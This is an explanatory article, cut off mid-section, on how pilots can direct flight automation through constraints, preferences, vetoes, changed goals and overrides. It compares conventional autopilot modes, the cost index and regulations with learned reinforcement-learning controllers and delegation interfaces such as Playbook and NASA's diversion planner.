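# Can pilots direct learned flight automation? Constraints, preferences, overrides and changed goals

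## What does it mean to direct a learned flight assistant?

Flight automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work, from keeping the wings level to following a whole route. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a study for NASA, traces autopilots back to simple wing-levelers and to the three-axis device that steadied Wiley Post's aircraft on his solo flight around the world in 1933. Engineers decide in advance how a conventional autopilot responds to each setting a pilot can enter. Researchers now also build flight controllers with machine learning, in which a program arrives at a rule for flying through practice, usually in a simulator. A learned flight assistant is a controller of this kind working under a pilot who supervises it and can take over.

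US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the outcome of a flight, however much automation is in use. Amy Pritchett stressed this point in a talk covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. Because pilots are responsible for the outcome, they need some way to change it, even when the automation flies well.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, regards automation as a tool. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA asks designers and pilots to avoid the words "assistant" and "teaming" because they can mislead people about what a system can do. The warning is relevant here because a pilot can tell a human copilot to take it easy on the way down and expect a sensible result, but calling software an "assistant" gives the pilot no reason to expect the same from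 it.

### Where the idea of directability comes from

Directability is the degree to which a person can change what an automated system does while it is working. This concern predates research on learned controllers. By 1991, aircraft automation could perform nearly all of the continuous control tasks on a flight and most of the discrete ones, and Billings asked what role that left for the pilot. Billings argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for safety, that commanding a flight requires an active role in it, and that an active role requires information. Automation should therefore never take command except in situations that designers have defined in advance. It should do what the pilot orders and never what the pilot has forbidden.

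Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that designers have to build in from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that users can redirect it fluently when they recognize a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people make up for machines that communicate and cooperate badly. A pilot who can only switch the automation off has an important way to intervene but cannot redirect it fluently, because correcting one part of the job means taking over all of it.

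In *Human Directability of Agents* (2001), Myers and Morley emphasize that a human supervisor defines policies that influence what software agents do during execution. "Policy" here means a standing instruction, as in everyday use, rather than the rule by which a program chooses its actions, as in machine learning. Their companion paper, *Directing Agent Communities* (2001), describes a prototype for disaster relief in which simulated trucks and helicopters gather information after a hurricane. The supervisor can require an agent to ask permission before it abandons any survey task above a certain priority, or to consult a human when it chooses the site of a base. The supervisor can also restrict helicopters to areas that trucks will not reach for more than a week.

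Such instructions could refer to the agents' options because people had written those options down. Each agent picked from a library of plans, and a plan could carry a description. For example, one way of finding a route might be described as optimal but slow, and another as rough but fast. The agent also made explicit decisions about whether to respond to an event, which plan to use, and how to fill in the blanks in that plan. A supervisor could reserve or restrict any of these decisions.

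In *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work jointly with people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) add predictability, meaning that a machine's actions should be predictable enough for others to rely on when planning their own. Aviation researchers have adopted the three terms, which appear together among the working terms of *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023). Research on AI programs that write software has a near synonym for directability, "steerability", which *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines as an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout a task.

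In coactive design, directability runs both ways and includes suggestions and warnings, so an alarm that prompts a pilot to climb would count as the machine directing the pilot. Whether the pilot can direct the machine is a narrower question, but the answer still depends on the other two properties, observability and predictability. A pilot who cannot see what the automation is doing or predict what it will do has little basis for telling it to do something else. Billings had already noticed that automation becomes harder for pilots to predict as it produces more behaviors in more varied circumstances. Learned controllers are harder still to predict because nobody wrote their behavior down.

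### How a policy learns to fly a descent

Suppose an aircraft at 12,000 ft has to descend to an airport beyond a ridge. The state is everything its automated controller receives at one moment: altitude, speed, heading, distance to the runway and perhaps the wind. An action is what the controller does next, such as lowering the nose, banking or reducing thrust. A learned policy is a rule for turning states into actions that engineers obtain by training instead of writing it by hand. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

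The training method in most of this work is reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the cycle. At time step *t* the policy receives the state *s*<sub>t</sub> and produces an action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The aircraft and its surroundings move to a new state *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, and the simulation returns a reward *R*<sub>t+1</sub>. Nobody supplies the correct action. The training program simulates a great many descents and adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In the usual notation it looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

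$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\right]$$

The sum adds the rewards over a descent of *T* steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over many descents.

The assistant's behavior therefore depends on the reward, which people choose. For a simulated landing task, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a reward that favors continual descent, subtracts points for g-force and engine thrust, and penalizes touching the ground short of the runway. The paper's central thesis is that no unambiguous model of good aircraft handling exists, so any such formula reflects someone's judgment. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each component of position error a weight of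 0.5, the roll, pitch and course angles 0.2 each, and the rates of rotation 0.1 each. The designers gave position the most weight because they mainly wanted the aircraft to follow a path.

A badly chosen reward produces a policy that optimizes for the wrong thing. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (2025) gives the example of a planner that would learn to leave the aircraft standing still if it were rewarded only for low fuel use.

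Suppose the reward for a descent subtracts one point for each minute of flight and *w* points for each unit of bumpiness. Suppose also that a route through cloud takes 14 minutes and has 3 units of bumpiness, while a route around it takes 17 minutes and has 1. With *w* = 1, the penalties are 17 and 18, so training favors the cloud. With *w* = 2, they are 20 and 19, so training favors the detour. A pilot who asks for a smoother ride is in effect asking for a larger *w*, but the designers fixed *w* before training, and the finished network has no input for it. If they chose *w* = 1, the network has only a tendency to fly through cloud, spread over all its parameters.

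A written autopilot mode has a specified response to each input, which an engineer can look up, whereas a trained network has only the responses that its training produced. If the network has no input for an instruction, the instruction cannot affect its output. If an input is added, training must also vary it and reward the right response to it. Otherwise, nobody can say what the network will do when a pilot uses that input.

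*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory project in which learned policies steer small spacecraft around another one to inspect it, while a separate safety filter checks each command. The team wanted operators to be able to change the weighting of mission goals in real time. One of the project's studies had trained agents over a range of weightings, but the method was not mature enough to include in the operators' interface. Operators could instead choose among agents trained beforehand, such as a fuel-saving one or a more aggressive one, but then had few ways to direct specific actions. The safety filter was much easier to direct because its limits were explicit settings that an operator could change, rank or switch off. This was one program with a prototype interface, so it does not prove that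 learned policies have to be this rigid, but it does show that they were the hard part to direct even for a team that had set out to make its system directable.

### One descent, several instructions

At 12,000 ft, the learned policy has begun the descent and the pilot is watching. The pilot tells it to stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge, and a little later asks it to favor a smooth ride over an early arrival. When the display shows a turn the policy is about to make, the pilot tells it not to make the turn. Finally, the pilot tells it to go to the other airport instead.

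Each of these is a directive, meaning any instruction the pilot gives during the flight, and with each the pilot asks for a different kind of change.

| Kind of directive | What the pilot does | In the descent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Sets a limit that the system must not cross | "Stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge" |
| Preference | States how to trade one aim against another | "Favor a smooth ride over an early arrival" |
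| Veto | Forbids one proposed action while the automation keeps working | "Do not make that turn" |
| Changed goal | Replaces the aim of the flight | "Go to the other airport instead" |
| Override | Replaces the automation's output with the pilot's own, for a moment or for good | The pilot takes the controls and flies the turn by hand |

The altitude limit cannot be traded against other goals. A descent that dips to 7,900 ft over the ridge has broken it, however comfortable the passengers were. No single bump violates the request for a smooth ride, and its effect can be judged only by how the whole descent balanced comfort against other goals. A pilot can veto a turn in advance only if the system displays the turn beforehand. The veto is also ambiguous, because "that turn" might mean this turn at this moment or any turn in that direction until further notice.

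Flying to the new airport may conflict with the pilot's earlier instructions. The route there might begin with the turn the pilot has just forbidden, or it might never cross the ridge, so the 8,000 ft limit that applies "until past the ridge" would never lapse. A human copilot would probably ask the pilot what to do, but software needs a rule. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, Myers and Morley (2002) describe the types of conflict that can arise between instructions and define methods for resolving them so that an agent can keep operating.

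### Four tests of a directive

A directive can fail at four points, and a system that gets past one of them may still fail at the next:

1. The system accepts the input.
2. It interprets the input as the pilot meant it.
3. It acts on it.
4. It says so when it cannot.

Aviation radio already has words for these distinctions. In the FAA's glossary, "wilco" means that the speaker has received a message, understands it and will comply. A pilot who cannot comply answers "unable", which *Every pilot's power word*, a training tip from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, calls the most enabling of all words. "Wilco" is a promise, and only the flight path shows whether the speaker has kept it.

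Acceptance is the easiest to check, but it shows the least about whether the pilot can direct the system. The system may have a field for a minimum altitude but no way to attach "until past the ridge", so the pilot can enter 8,000 ft but must remember to remove it later. To interpret the instruction correctly, the system must also measure the 8,000 ft from sea level, if that is what the pilot meant, and place the end of the ridge where the pilot would. A display that draws the limit and the point where it ends lets the pilot catch a mistake before it matters, whereas a message that only says "accepted" does not.

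To find out whether the system acts on a directive, testers can fly the same descent in the same wind with and without it. They need both flights because a policy that crosses the ridge at 9,000 ft after the pilot's instruction might have done so anyway. The tests should include cases in which the policy would go below 8,000 ft without the instruction. For the smooth-ride directive, testers need many such pairs of flights.

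Conventional automation has failed here too. Billings reports that some aircraft occasionally turned outbound along the radio beam leading to the runway when they should have followed it inbound. Billings adds that it makes little difference to the pilot whether the hardware, the software or a badly defined function is to blame. In other cases, high-performance aircraft climbed so fast toward a selected altitude that their pilots doubted they would stop there. The pilots intervened to slow the climb, which disabled a function that was working properly.

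The last test is the hardest for a learned policy. A network produces an action for every state it receives, and it has no way to signal "unable" unless designers add one. It keeps producing actions even outside the conditions it was trained on, where Hobbs and colleagues warn that it may fail.

The need could easily arise in the descent. If the ridge lies 15 nautical miles short of a runway near sea level, an aircraft that crosses it at 8,000 ft must then lose about 530 ft per mile, compared with roughly 320 ft on a normal three-degree approach. The policy might need a steep, uncomfortable descent or a longer route to do that. If the system reports the problem at 12,000 ft, the pilot can still choose between these or pick the other airport, but most of those options are gone by the time the aircraft is over the ridge.

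## How do pilots direct a conventional autopilot?

An airline pilot directs the automation mainly through two devices. The mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons just below the windshield, takes short-term instructions such as a heading or an altitude. The flight management system is a computer that stores the whole route, and pilots type changes into it on a keypad. Both send instructions to the autopilot, which moves the flight controls, and the autothrust, which sets engine power. Regulators call this equipment the flight guidance system, but the term excludes route planning.

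### The mode control panel

The panel typically has windows for speed, heading, vertical speed and altitude. The pilot turns a knob to set the number in a window and presses a button to choose a mode, which determines how the autopilot uses that number. In heading select mode, for example, if the pilot changes the heading from 090 to 120 degrees, the aircraft turns right until it reaches 120.

An autopilot has several modes for descending, which differ in what they hold constant. In vertical speed mode, it keeps the selected rate of descent. In flight level change mode, it keeps the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose while the autothrust reduces power, so the rate of descent can vary. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers on complying with its rules, describes how each mode is expected to behave.

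Suppose a pilot at 12,000 ft sets 8,000 ft in the altitude window and selects a descent of 1,500 ft per minute. Vertical speed mode is now engaged, which means it is controlling the aircraft. Another mode, altitude capture, is armed, which means it is ready to engage. About two and a half minutes later, as the aircraft nears 8,000 ft, altitude capture engages and levels it off. Altitude hold then keeps it there.

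The terminology of conventional automation distinguishes receiving an instruction from carrying it out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the terms in guidance published with *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*. To "select" is to request a function. A mode is "armed" when the intent to change to it is established but the conditions for the change are not yet met, and "engaged" when the system has satisfied the request.

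Pilots read the modes on their main flight display. The US rule on airliner autopilots, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires manufacturers to show the current mode and any armed modes. The position of a switch, which shows only what the pilot asked for, does not count as the indication.

The altitude window also limits descents that the pilot has programmed into the flight management system. If the programmed path leads down to 3,000 ft but the window still reads 8,000, the aircraft should level off at 8,000. The FAA makes an exception for the final approach to a runway, because by then the pilot has usually set the window to the altitude for a missed approach, the climb that follows if the crew abandons the landing.

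Two entries on the panel can contradict each other. In one of the FAA's examples, a pilot engages a climb at a set vertical speed and then selects an altitude below the aircraft, so the aircraft climbs away from its target. The FAA recommends that the display make both the conflict and the system's default action clear. It also recommends that designers prevent some combinations, such as controlling speed through the elevator and the autothrust at the same time.

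### Routes, altitudes and times

In the flight management system, a route is a list of named positions called waypoints. Pilots can add or delete waypoints, fly directly to one of them, or replace the arrival or the destination. The navigation display normally shows the change as a provisional route, which the pilot confirms before the aircraft follows it.

A pilot can attach an altitude constraint to a waypoint, such as "at", "at or above" or "at or below" 8,000 ft. The system calculates a descent path that meets the constraints. To stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge, the pilot would enter "at or above 8,000" at a waypoint just beyond it. If the aircraft descends all the way to that waypoint and is still at or above 8,000 ft there, it cannot have been lower earlier. The constraint lapses automatically once the aircraft passes the waypoint.

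Because these limits are attached to waypoints, they can disappear when the goal changes. If the pilot reroutes to the other airport and a waypoint drops out of the route, its constraint is removed too, even if there is still high ground below. The number in the altitude window, however, stays until somebody changes it.

Many systems also accept a required time of arrival at a waypoint, which they try to meet by adjusting speed. This can change the arrival time only slightly. According to tables in Airbus' *Getting to Grips with the Cost Index* (1998), an A300-600 or A310 flying 1,000 nautical miles at the fastest setting listed arrives about 10 minutes sooner than at the most fuel-efficient one, and burns 600 kg more fuel. For an A320 about to begin its descent, the difference in time is 2 minutes 40 seconds.

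When the system predicts that the aircraft cannot meet a constraint, it alerts the pilot. Boeing's flight management computers can display "UNABLE NEXT ALTITUDE". On Airbus aircraft, an asterisk beside the constraint turns from magenta to amber. The system does not choose a longer route or give another constraint lower priority. The pilot decides whether to extend the speedbrakes, ask the controller for more distance or give up the constraint. Conventional automation therefore passes the last of the four tests, since it can signal "unable", but only for requests that it has a field for. The prediction behind the signal is also only as good as the data the crew has entered, and Airbus calls accurate descent winds vital to a good calculation.

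### The cost index

Altitude and time entries are limits or targets. The cost index is a preference, because it sets how much extra fuel the flight should burn to save a minute. Airlines calculate it from their own costs, and pilots enter it as a single number.

Airbus derives it from the cost of a trip:

$$C = C_F F + C_T T + C_0$$

Here *F* is the fuel burned in kilograms, *T* is the flight time in minutes, *C*<sub>F</sub> is the price of a kilogram of fuel, *C*<sub>T</sub> is the cost of a minute of flight, such as crew pay and maintenance, and *C*<sub>0</sub> covers costs that do not depend on time. The fixed costs make no difference to the choice of speed. Dividing the rest by the fuel price leaves the quantity that the system minimizes:

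$$F + CI \times T, \qquad CI = \frac{C_T}{C_F}$$

If time costs 30 euros a minute and fuel costs 0.75 euros a kilogram, the cost index is 30 / 0.75 = 40 kg per minute. The system will burn up to 40 kg of extra fuel to save a minute.

Airbus published figures for the time and fuel a 60-tonne A320 needs to descend from 37,000 ft in still air, all measured from the same point in cruise. The last column is calculated from these figures using the example prices.

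| Cost index entered (kg/min) | Descent speed (knots) | Time (min) | Fuel (kg) | Fuel + 40 × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 19.0 | 138 | 898 |
| 20 | 278 | 17.8 | 157 | 869 |
| 40 | 311 | 16.8 | 187 | 859 |
| 60 | 339 | 16.4 | 207 | 863 |
| 80 | 342 | 16.3 | 210 | 862 |

The total cost is lowest at an index of 40, as expected. Compared with 40, an index of 0 would save 49 kg of fuel, but the descent would take 2.2 minutes longer and cost about 29 euros more overall. The total hardly changes between 40 and 80, so a somewhat wrong index in that range adds little cost.

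The cost index works like the weight *w* in the earlier example of the cloud and the detour, but *w* was fixed before training, whereas a pilot can change the cost index during the flight and the system recalculates its speeds. Airbus suggests doing so when strong winds threaten passengers' connections or when fuel is running short. It advises crews to try the new value on a secondary flight plan first and check the predicted fuel. The pilot can therefore see roughly how a preference will affect the flight before the aircraft acts on it.

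Even with a number this simple, an airline can enter the wrong value. *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007) defines Boeing's index as dollars per hour divided by cents per pound, so an Airbus index of 40 is about 53 in Boeing's units. Airbus also found that some airlines chose a value that reproduced a familiar cruise speed, and others adapted one from a different aircraft model. The system would optimize for any of these values, even though they did not reflect the airline's actual time and fuel costs. The correct value also changes with prices. Jeppesen (2026), a supplier of flight-planning products, reports that fuel's share of airline operating expenses rose from 25.4 to 31.4 percent in one year. In the example above, a rise in the fuel price from 0.75 to 1 euro would lower the correct index from 40 to 30.

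Airbus warns pilots against using the index to obtain a particular speed. If a controller asks for a particular speed, the pilot should select it on the panel and return to the calculated speed when the restriction ends. Pilots enter preferences and direct commands separately, and a direct command overrides the preference while it is selected.

### Disconnecting and overpowering the autopilot

The pilot can always take over and fly by hand. Under § 25.1329 in the eCFR, each control wheel, or whatever replaces it, must have a button that disconnects the autopilot, and the thrust levers must have buttons that disconnect the autothrust. The pilots must get a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions, disconnecting must not cause more than a slight disturbance to the flight path, one that the crew can easily handle and that does not significantly reduce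 safety margins. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disconnect on command.

A pilot in a hurry, for example to avoid another aircraft, may simply push or pull on the controls. Regulators use the word "override" only for this case, in which the crew opposes or alters what the system is doing without first disconnecting it. Under the US rule, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew does this. EASA's counterpart, CS 25.1329, is nearly identical but refers to an "unsafe condition". Neither rule requires the autopilot to disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls. The US rule for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), explicitly requires that one pilot be able to overpower the system.

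Under FAA guidance for airliners, the autopilot should disconnect when a pilot applies enough force to suggest an intention to overpower it. On some aircraft types, this is about 25 lb at the column or wheel, and more during approach and landing to prevent nuisance disconnections. The autopilot should stay connected if a pilot bumps the column while getting into the seat.

Automatic trim can become dangerous if the autopilot does not disconnect when the pilot pushes on the controls, either because it is not designed to or because the push is too gentle. Trim relieves steady loads on the controls. If it runs against the pilot's push, the load builds up, and the aircraft may pitch sharply when the autopilot disconnects. The FAA therefore recommends that trim not work against the pilot.

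The guidance is not binding, and when the FAA introduced the current rule in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), it covered only new designs and significant changes to existing ones. Even so, almost all transport airplanes have some protection. In a December 2016 reply, printed in the *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document*, the FAA said it knew of only one type of transport airplane, the Saab 2000, that had none of three features: an autopilot that disconnects under force, one that disconnects when the pilot uses the main pitch trim switch, and a cut-out that responds when the pilot's inputs oppose the trim.

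A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, but the aircraft may already be hard to control by then. An autopilot can compensate for ice or unbalanced fuel for a long time without the crew noticing, until it has almost no control left to apply. The FAA reports from service experience that this can lead to loss of control after the autopilot disengages. It recommends alerting the crew early, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

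### What engineers can test

Pilots use the panel to enter a few numbers and choose from a limited set of modes. Within a mode, each input has a fixed meaning, and the display shows which mode is engaged. Engineers can therefore write down the correct response before a test. To check the altitude limit, they can set 8,000 ft, start a descent in each vertical mode and see whether the aircraft levels off at that altitude.

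Under the FAA's guidance, the aircraft should still level off if the pilot changes the rate of descent on the way down, or if the pilot selects another vertical mode or corrects the altimeter's pressure setting just as altitude capture begins. Testers cannot fly every combination of weight, wind and speed, but they know what would count as a failure in each one they fly.

### When pilots lose track of the mode

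Fixed meanings help only if the pilot knows which mode is engaged. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would have been right if the device had been in a different mode. Such an error can occur only when the user has lost track of the mode and the device responds to the same input differently in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares it to pressing the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player and turning off the television instead.

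On Airbus aircraft, one knob sets either the vertical speed or the angle of the flight path, depending on the mode. At a ground speed of 240 knots, an aircraft on a 3-degree descent loses about 1,270 ft per minute. A pilot who wants 3 degrees but sets 3,000 ft per minute by mistake descends more than twice as fast, even though the autopilot is following its setting correctly.

The mode can also change without the pilot doing anything at that moment. Altitude capture engages by itself, and speed protection can do so when the aircraft gets too fast or too slow. The FAA singles out altitude capture because the pilot's actions may have different effects during the short time it is engaged. One approved design protects the level-off by blocking most other vertical modes until it is complete, so pressing the vertical speed button during that time has no effect. Some versions of altitude capture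 have confused pilots in service, which could lead aircraft to miss their assigned altitudes.

Sarter and Woods (1993) documented these problems under a NASA contract. They collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing. Their 1995 paper, *How in the world did we ever get into that mode*, draws on a series of such studies. In it, they argue that designers create new kinds of error when they add modes without helping pilots keep track of them, and that the growing autonomy of these systems seems to have produced new types of mode problem.

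The regulators' evidence is consistent with this. The FAA reports that crews have confused the speed and heading knobs, and that pilots who changed aircraft types have pressed the go-around button when they meant to disconnect the autothrust, or the reverse. It also concludes from experience in service that a busy crew may not notice a mode change from the display alone. Reports like these show which errors occur, but not how often.

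The FAA's 2006 rule required clearer displays to address such weaknesses, but the weaknesses persist. In the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, Barshi traces the literature from 1989 to 2024 on "automation surprises", in which automation behaves in ways its supervisor did not expect, and concludes that people still struggle to supervise automation.

### Intentions without a button

Even a pilot who knows every mode may want something that the system provides no way to enter. In the descent over the ridge, the pilot can enter the altitude limit as a constraint and the other airport as a new destination, and can take over manually at any time. The other two instructions don't match the available inputs as well.

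Pilots have no button for blocking a single turn, so to stop one that the flight management system is about to make, they can select the present heading on the panel. The aircraft then flies straight ahead, but it stops following the programmed route, and the pilots have to do the lateral navigation until they engage the route again.

The cost index cannot express "favor a smooth ride over an early arrival" either, because it weighs time only against fuel. Lowering it would slow the aircraft, which might soften the bumps but would not take it around the cloud. The pilot has to look at the weather, decide where the air is likely to be smooth and enter a heading or a new waypoint. The autopilot receives the heading without the reason for it, so if the cloud drifts into the new path, the aircraft will fly into it unless the pilot chooses another heading.

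## How might a pilot direct a more capable assistant?

A pilot who selects a heading to avoid a cloud cannot tell the automation about the cloud itself. Researchers have proposed several ways for pilots to communicate more of what they want, such as a task, a priority or a condition, and leave the details to the automation. Most of the systems they tested followed human-written rules, so the results are mainly evidence about interfaces rather than learned policies.

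### Approving an action or stopping it

Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to approve it. Under management by exception, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the pilot stops it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) sets out Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which puts management by consent at level five and management by exception, with a limited time for the human to veto, at level six.

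Kirwan describes a prototype of each kind from HAIKU, a European research project. Both use machine learning, but neither flies an aircraft. COMBI helps an airline crew find another airport when weather has closed both the destination and the alternate. Crews can need 12 to 15 minutes for this, while COMBI offers up to three airports in less than a minute. The crew can query the selection before choosing one. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant puts arriving and departing aircraft in order for control towers at single-runway airports. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the assistant's new sequence takes effect.

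Suppose the policy flying the descent is about to make the turn the pilot dislikes, and the pilot is busy on the radio. Under consent, the aircraft does not turn, which is dangerous if the turn would have kept it clear of high ground. Under exception, it turns unless the pilot vetoes it. Designers who choose consent therefore have to make sure that doing nothing is safe, and those who choose exception have to warn the pilot early enough to veto the turn. At 240 knots an aircraft covers a nautical mile in 15 seconds, so a 15-second veto window must open at least a nautical mile before the turn.

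In either design, the pilot can only respond to what the automation has proposed. A veto rules out a turn without indicating where to go instead, so the pilot may have to reject several turns in a row. Pilots can also start approving proposals out of habit. Kirwan cites Raja Parasuraman's work on people who stop cross-checking their automation, a bias summed up as "looking but not seeing".

### Calling a play

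Delegation interfaces let the operator specify more. In the best-known design, the Playbook, the operator calls a named plan, as a sports coach calls a play, and adds as much detail as the situation needs. Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007) that the operator and the automation must share a task model for this to work. The model breaks each task into smaller ones, and the operator can give instructions at any level.

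Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five things that an operator can supply. The examples below apply them to the descent.

| What the operator supplies | In the descent | What the automation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get us to the other airport" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Plan | "Fly the arrival through the valley" | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
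| Constraint | "Stay above 8,000 ft until past the ridge" | Avoid what the operator has ruled out, or report that it cannot |
| Stipulation | "Pass over this waypoint on the way" | Include it, or report that it cannot |
| Policy | "A smooth ride matters more than an early arrival" | Choose the options that score best under the policy |

"Policy" here means a statement of priorities, so it is a preference in the sense used for the descent. Miller attaches a duty to report failure to the other four but not to policy. That leaves a gap, because a pilot who asks for a smooth ride would want to know if every available route is rough.

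Miller's prototype was for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions before takeoff. The operator first picks one of three mission types, such as "Airfield Denial". The task model already contains that mission's main parts: the flight in, the attack and the flight out. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to have the planning software work out the rest. To control how the aircraft fly in, the operator can open that part of the plan and choose, for example, a formation or a dispersed approach. A complete plan for several aircraft takes as few as five selections. If the chosen targets are too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports that it has no workable plan.

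The prototype handled plans and stipulations. Prohibitions, such as an order not to fly through a certain valley, would have needed additions to the interface and the planner. Miller's team was still working on changes made during flight.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple Playbook and presents the results as initial evidence that delegation interfaces work. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoints or both. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa had twenty pilots evaluate a Playbook for flying an airliner alone with an automated teammate. The pilots preferred it for collaborating with the automation, and the interviews suggested that human-like communication is critical for making decisions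 together.

### NASA's diversion planner

NASA researchers adopted plays while studying whether one pilot, with help from automation and a ground operator, could fly an airliner that now needs two. Their Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends diversion airports. It scores airports on factors such as weather, fuel, distance, terrain and facilities, then ranks them by their combined scores.

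In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe an early trial in which five dispatchers and five airline pilots could adjust how much each factor counted in the planner. But they could not see enough of what the planner was doing to use this control well. One participant could not always tell whether it was prioritizing weather, distance or time, and relied more on personal judgment as a result.

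*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) tested a version that displayed both the factors and their weights. Operators could call 13 plays, each of which loaded preset weights and opened a checklist that divided the work between the operator and the automation. In one example, the "Medical Emergency" play gave extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time, and the planner ranked Cheyenne first because it had a trauma center 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center was farther from the runway. An operator who cared more about arriving quickly could raise the weight for arrival time and run the ranking again.

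Four dispatchers and two airline pilots each worked two 50-minute sessions at a ground station, once with these features and once without. They followed up to 30 simulated aircraft and handled about six diversions per session. On a nine-point scale, their confidence in the diversions they chose averaged 7.83 with the features and 6.33 without, a statistically significant difference. They rated the weights 8.33 for usefulness in making the decision. Their ratings of the planner's own recommendations rose from 5.33 to 6.67, but with six participants a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

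All six operators wanted a tool like this for real flights but were reluctant to let it make the decision. One said it "needs some TLC to be trusted". The comparison tested the weights together with the checklist and the new display, so it cannot show how much the weights contributed. The operators' greater confidence also does not show that they picked better airports.

NASA then put the tools on an electronic flight bag, a portable computer for pilots, in a simulated cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the tools and three without. The pilots clearly preferred having the tools, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in workload, trust or situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Programmers had supplied all of the agent's knowledge, and Battiste and colleagues say the agent only mimicked intelligence.

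Pilots could settle some of these choices in advance. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose working agreements that state the goals, the procedures and who is responsible for what. Responsibility can depend on conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route on its own but ask the operator whether to proceed if it detects a possible hazard. An agreement could also let the automation make small deviations without asking, or set a minimum saving in cost or risk before it proposes a new route, so that it does not interrupt the pilot every time the wind shifts.

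A working agreement thus lets the pilot decide beforehand which actions need the pilot's consent and which the assistant can take unless the pilot objects. Shively and colleagues describe this concept but do not test it. They suggest that responsibilities could shift when the pilot is overloaded, but do not explain how an overloaded pilot would notice the shift.

### The descent under two designs

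Suppose designers built a Playbook for airline descents and added the prohibitions that Miller's prototype lacked. At 12,000 ft the pilot calls an "arrival" play, which the task model breaks into crossing the ridge, joining the approach and landing. The pilot attaches "not below 8,000 ft" to the crossing. Because the limit is attached to that task, it still applies if the pilot changes the destination and the new route also crosses the ridge. A flight management system attaches the limit to a waypoint, so removing the waypoint can remove the limit too.

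Next the pilot rules out the turn. The planner looks for another route that satisfies every instruction. If it finds none, it reports this while the aircraft is still high enough to have alternatives. The planner treats the request for a smooth ride as a policy and uses it to choose among the remaining routes.

NASA's planner would help the same pilot choose between the two airports. Suppose it scores each airport from 0 to 10 on weather and arrival time, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. These scores are invented for illustration:

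| | Weather | Arrival time | Total with weights 1 and 2 | Total with weights 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original airport | 4 | 9 | 22 | 26 |
| Other airport | 8 | 6 | 20 | 28 |

At first the original airport ranks higher. When the pilot raises the weight on weather from 1 to 2, the other airport ranks higher, and the pilot sees this before committing to anything. But the pilot can't use the weights to set the altitude limit or the forbidden turn, and would have to enter those somewhere else.

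Both designs depend on software that compares a list of options described in terms the pilot also uses, but a network that turns states directly into actions has no such list.

### How people use different levels of control

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, let people choose how closely to direct an agent. Sixty students and faculty members, most of them with plenty of video game experience, played a reconnaissance game. Each flew one aircraft while the agent flew another, and together they had four minutes per round to identify targets and the weapons that hostile targets carried. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range. The player could switch the agent between three modes at any time:

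- In Auto, the agent set its own priorities, using its remaining health, the number of hostile targets nearby and the places where unknown targets were densest.
- In Priorities, the player chose which part of the map to search and whether to look for weapons as well as targets, and the agent chose its own path.
- In Override, the player sent the agent to a point or told it to hold, and its normal path planning stopped. This resembles selecting a heading on an autopilot more than taking over the controls.

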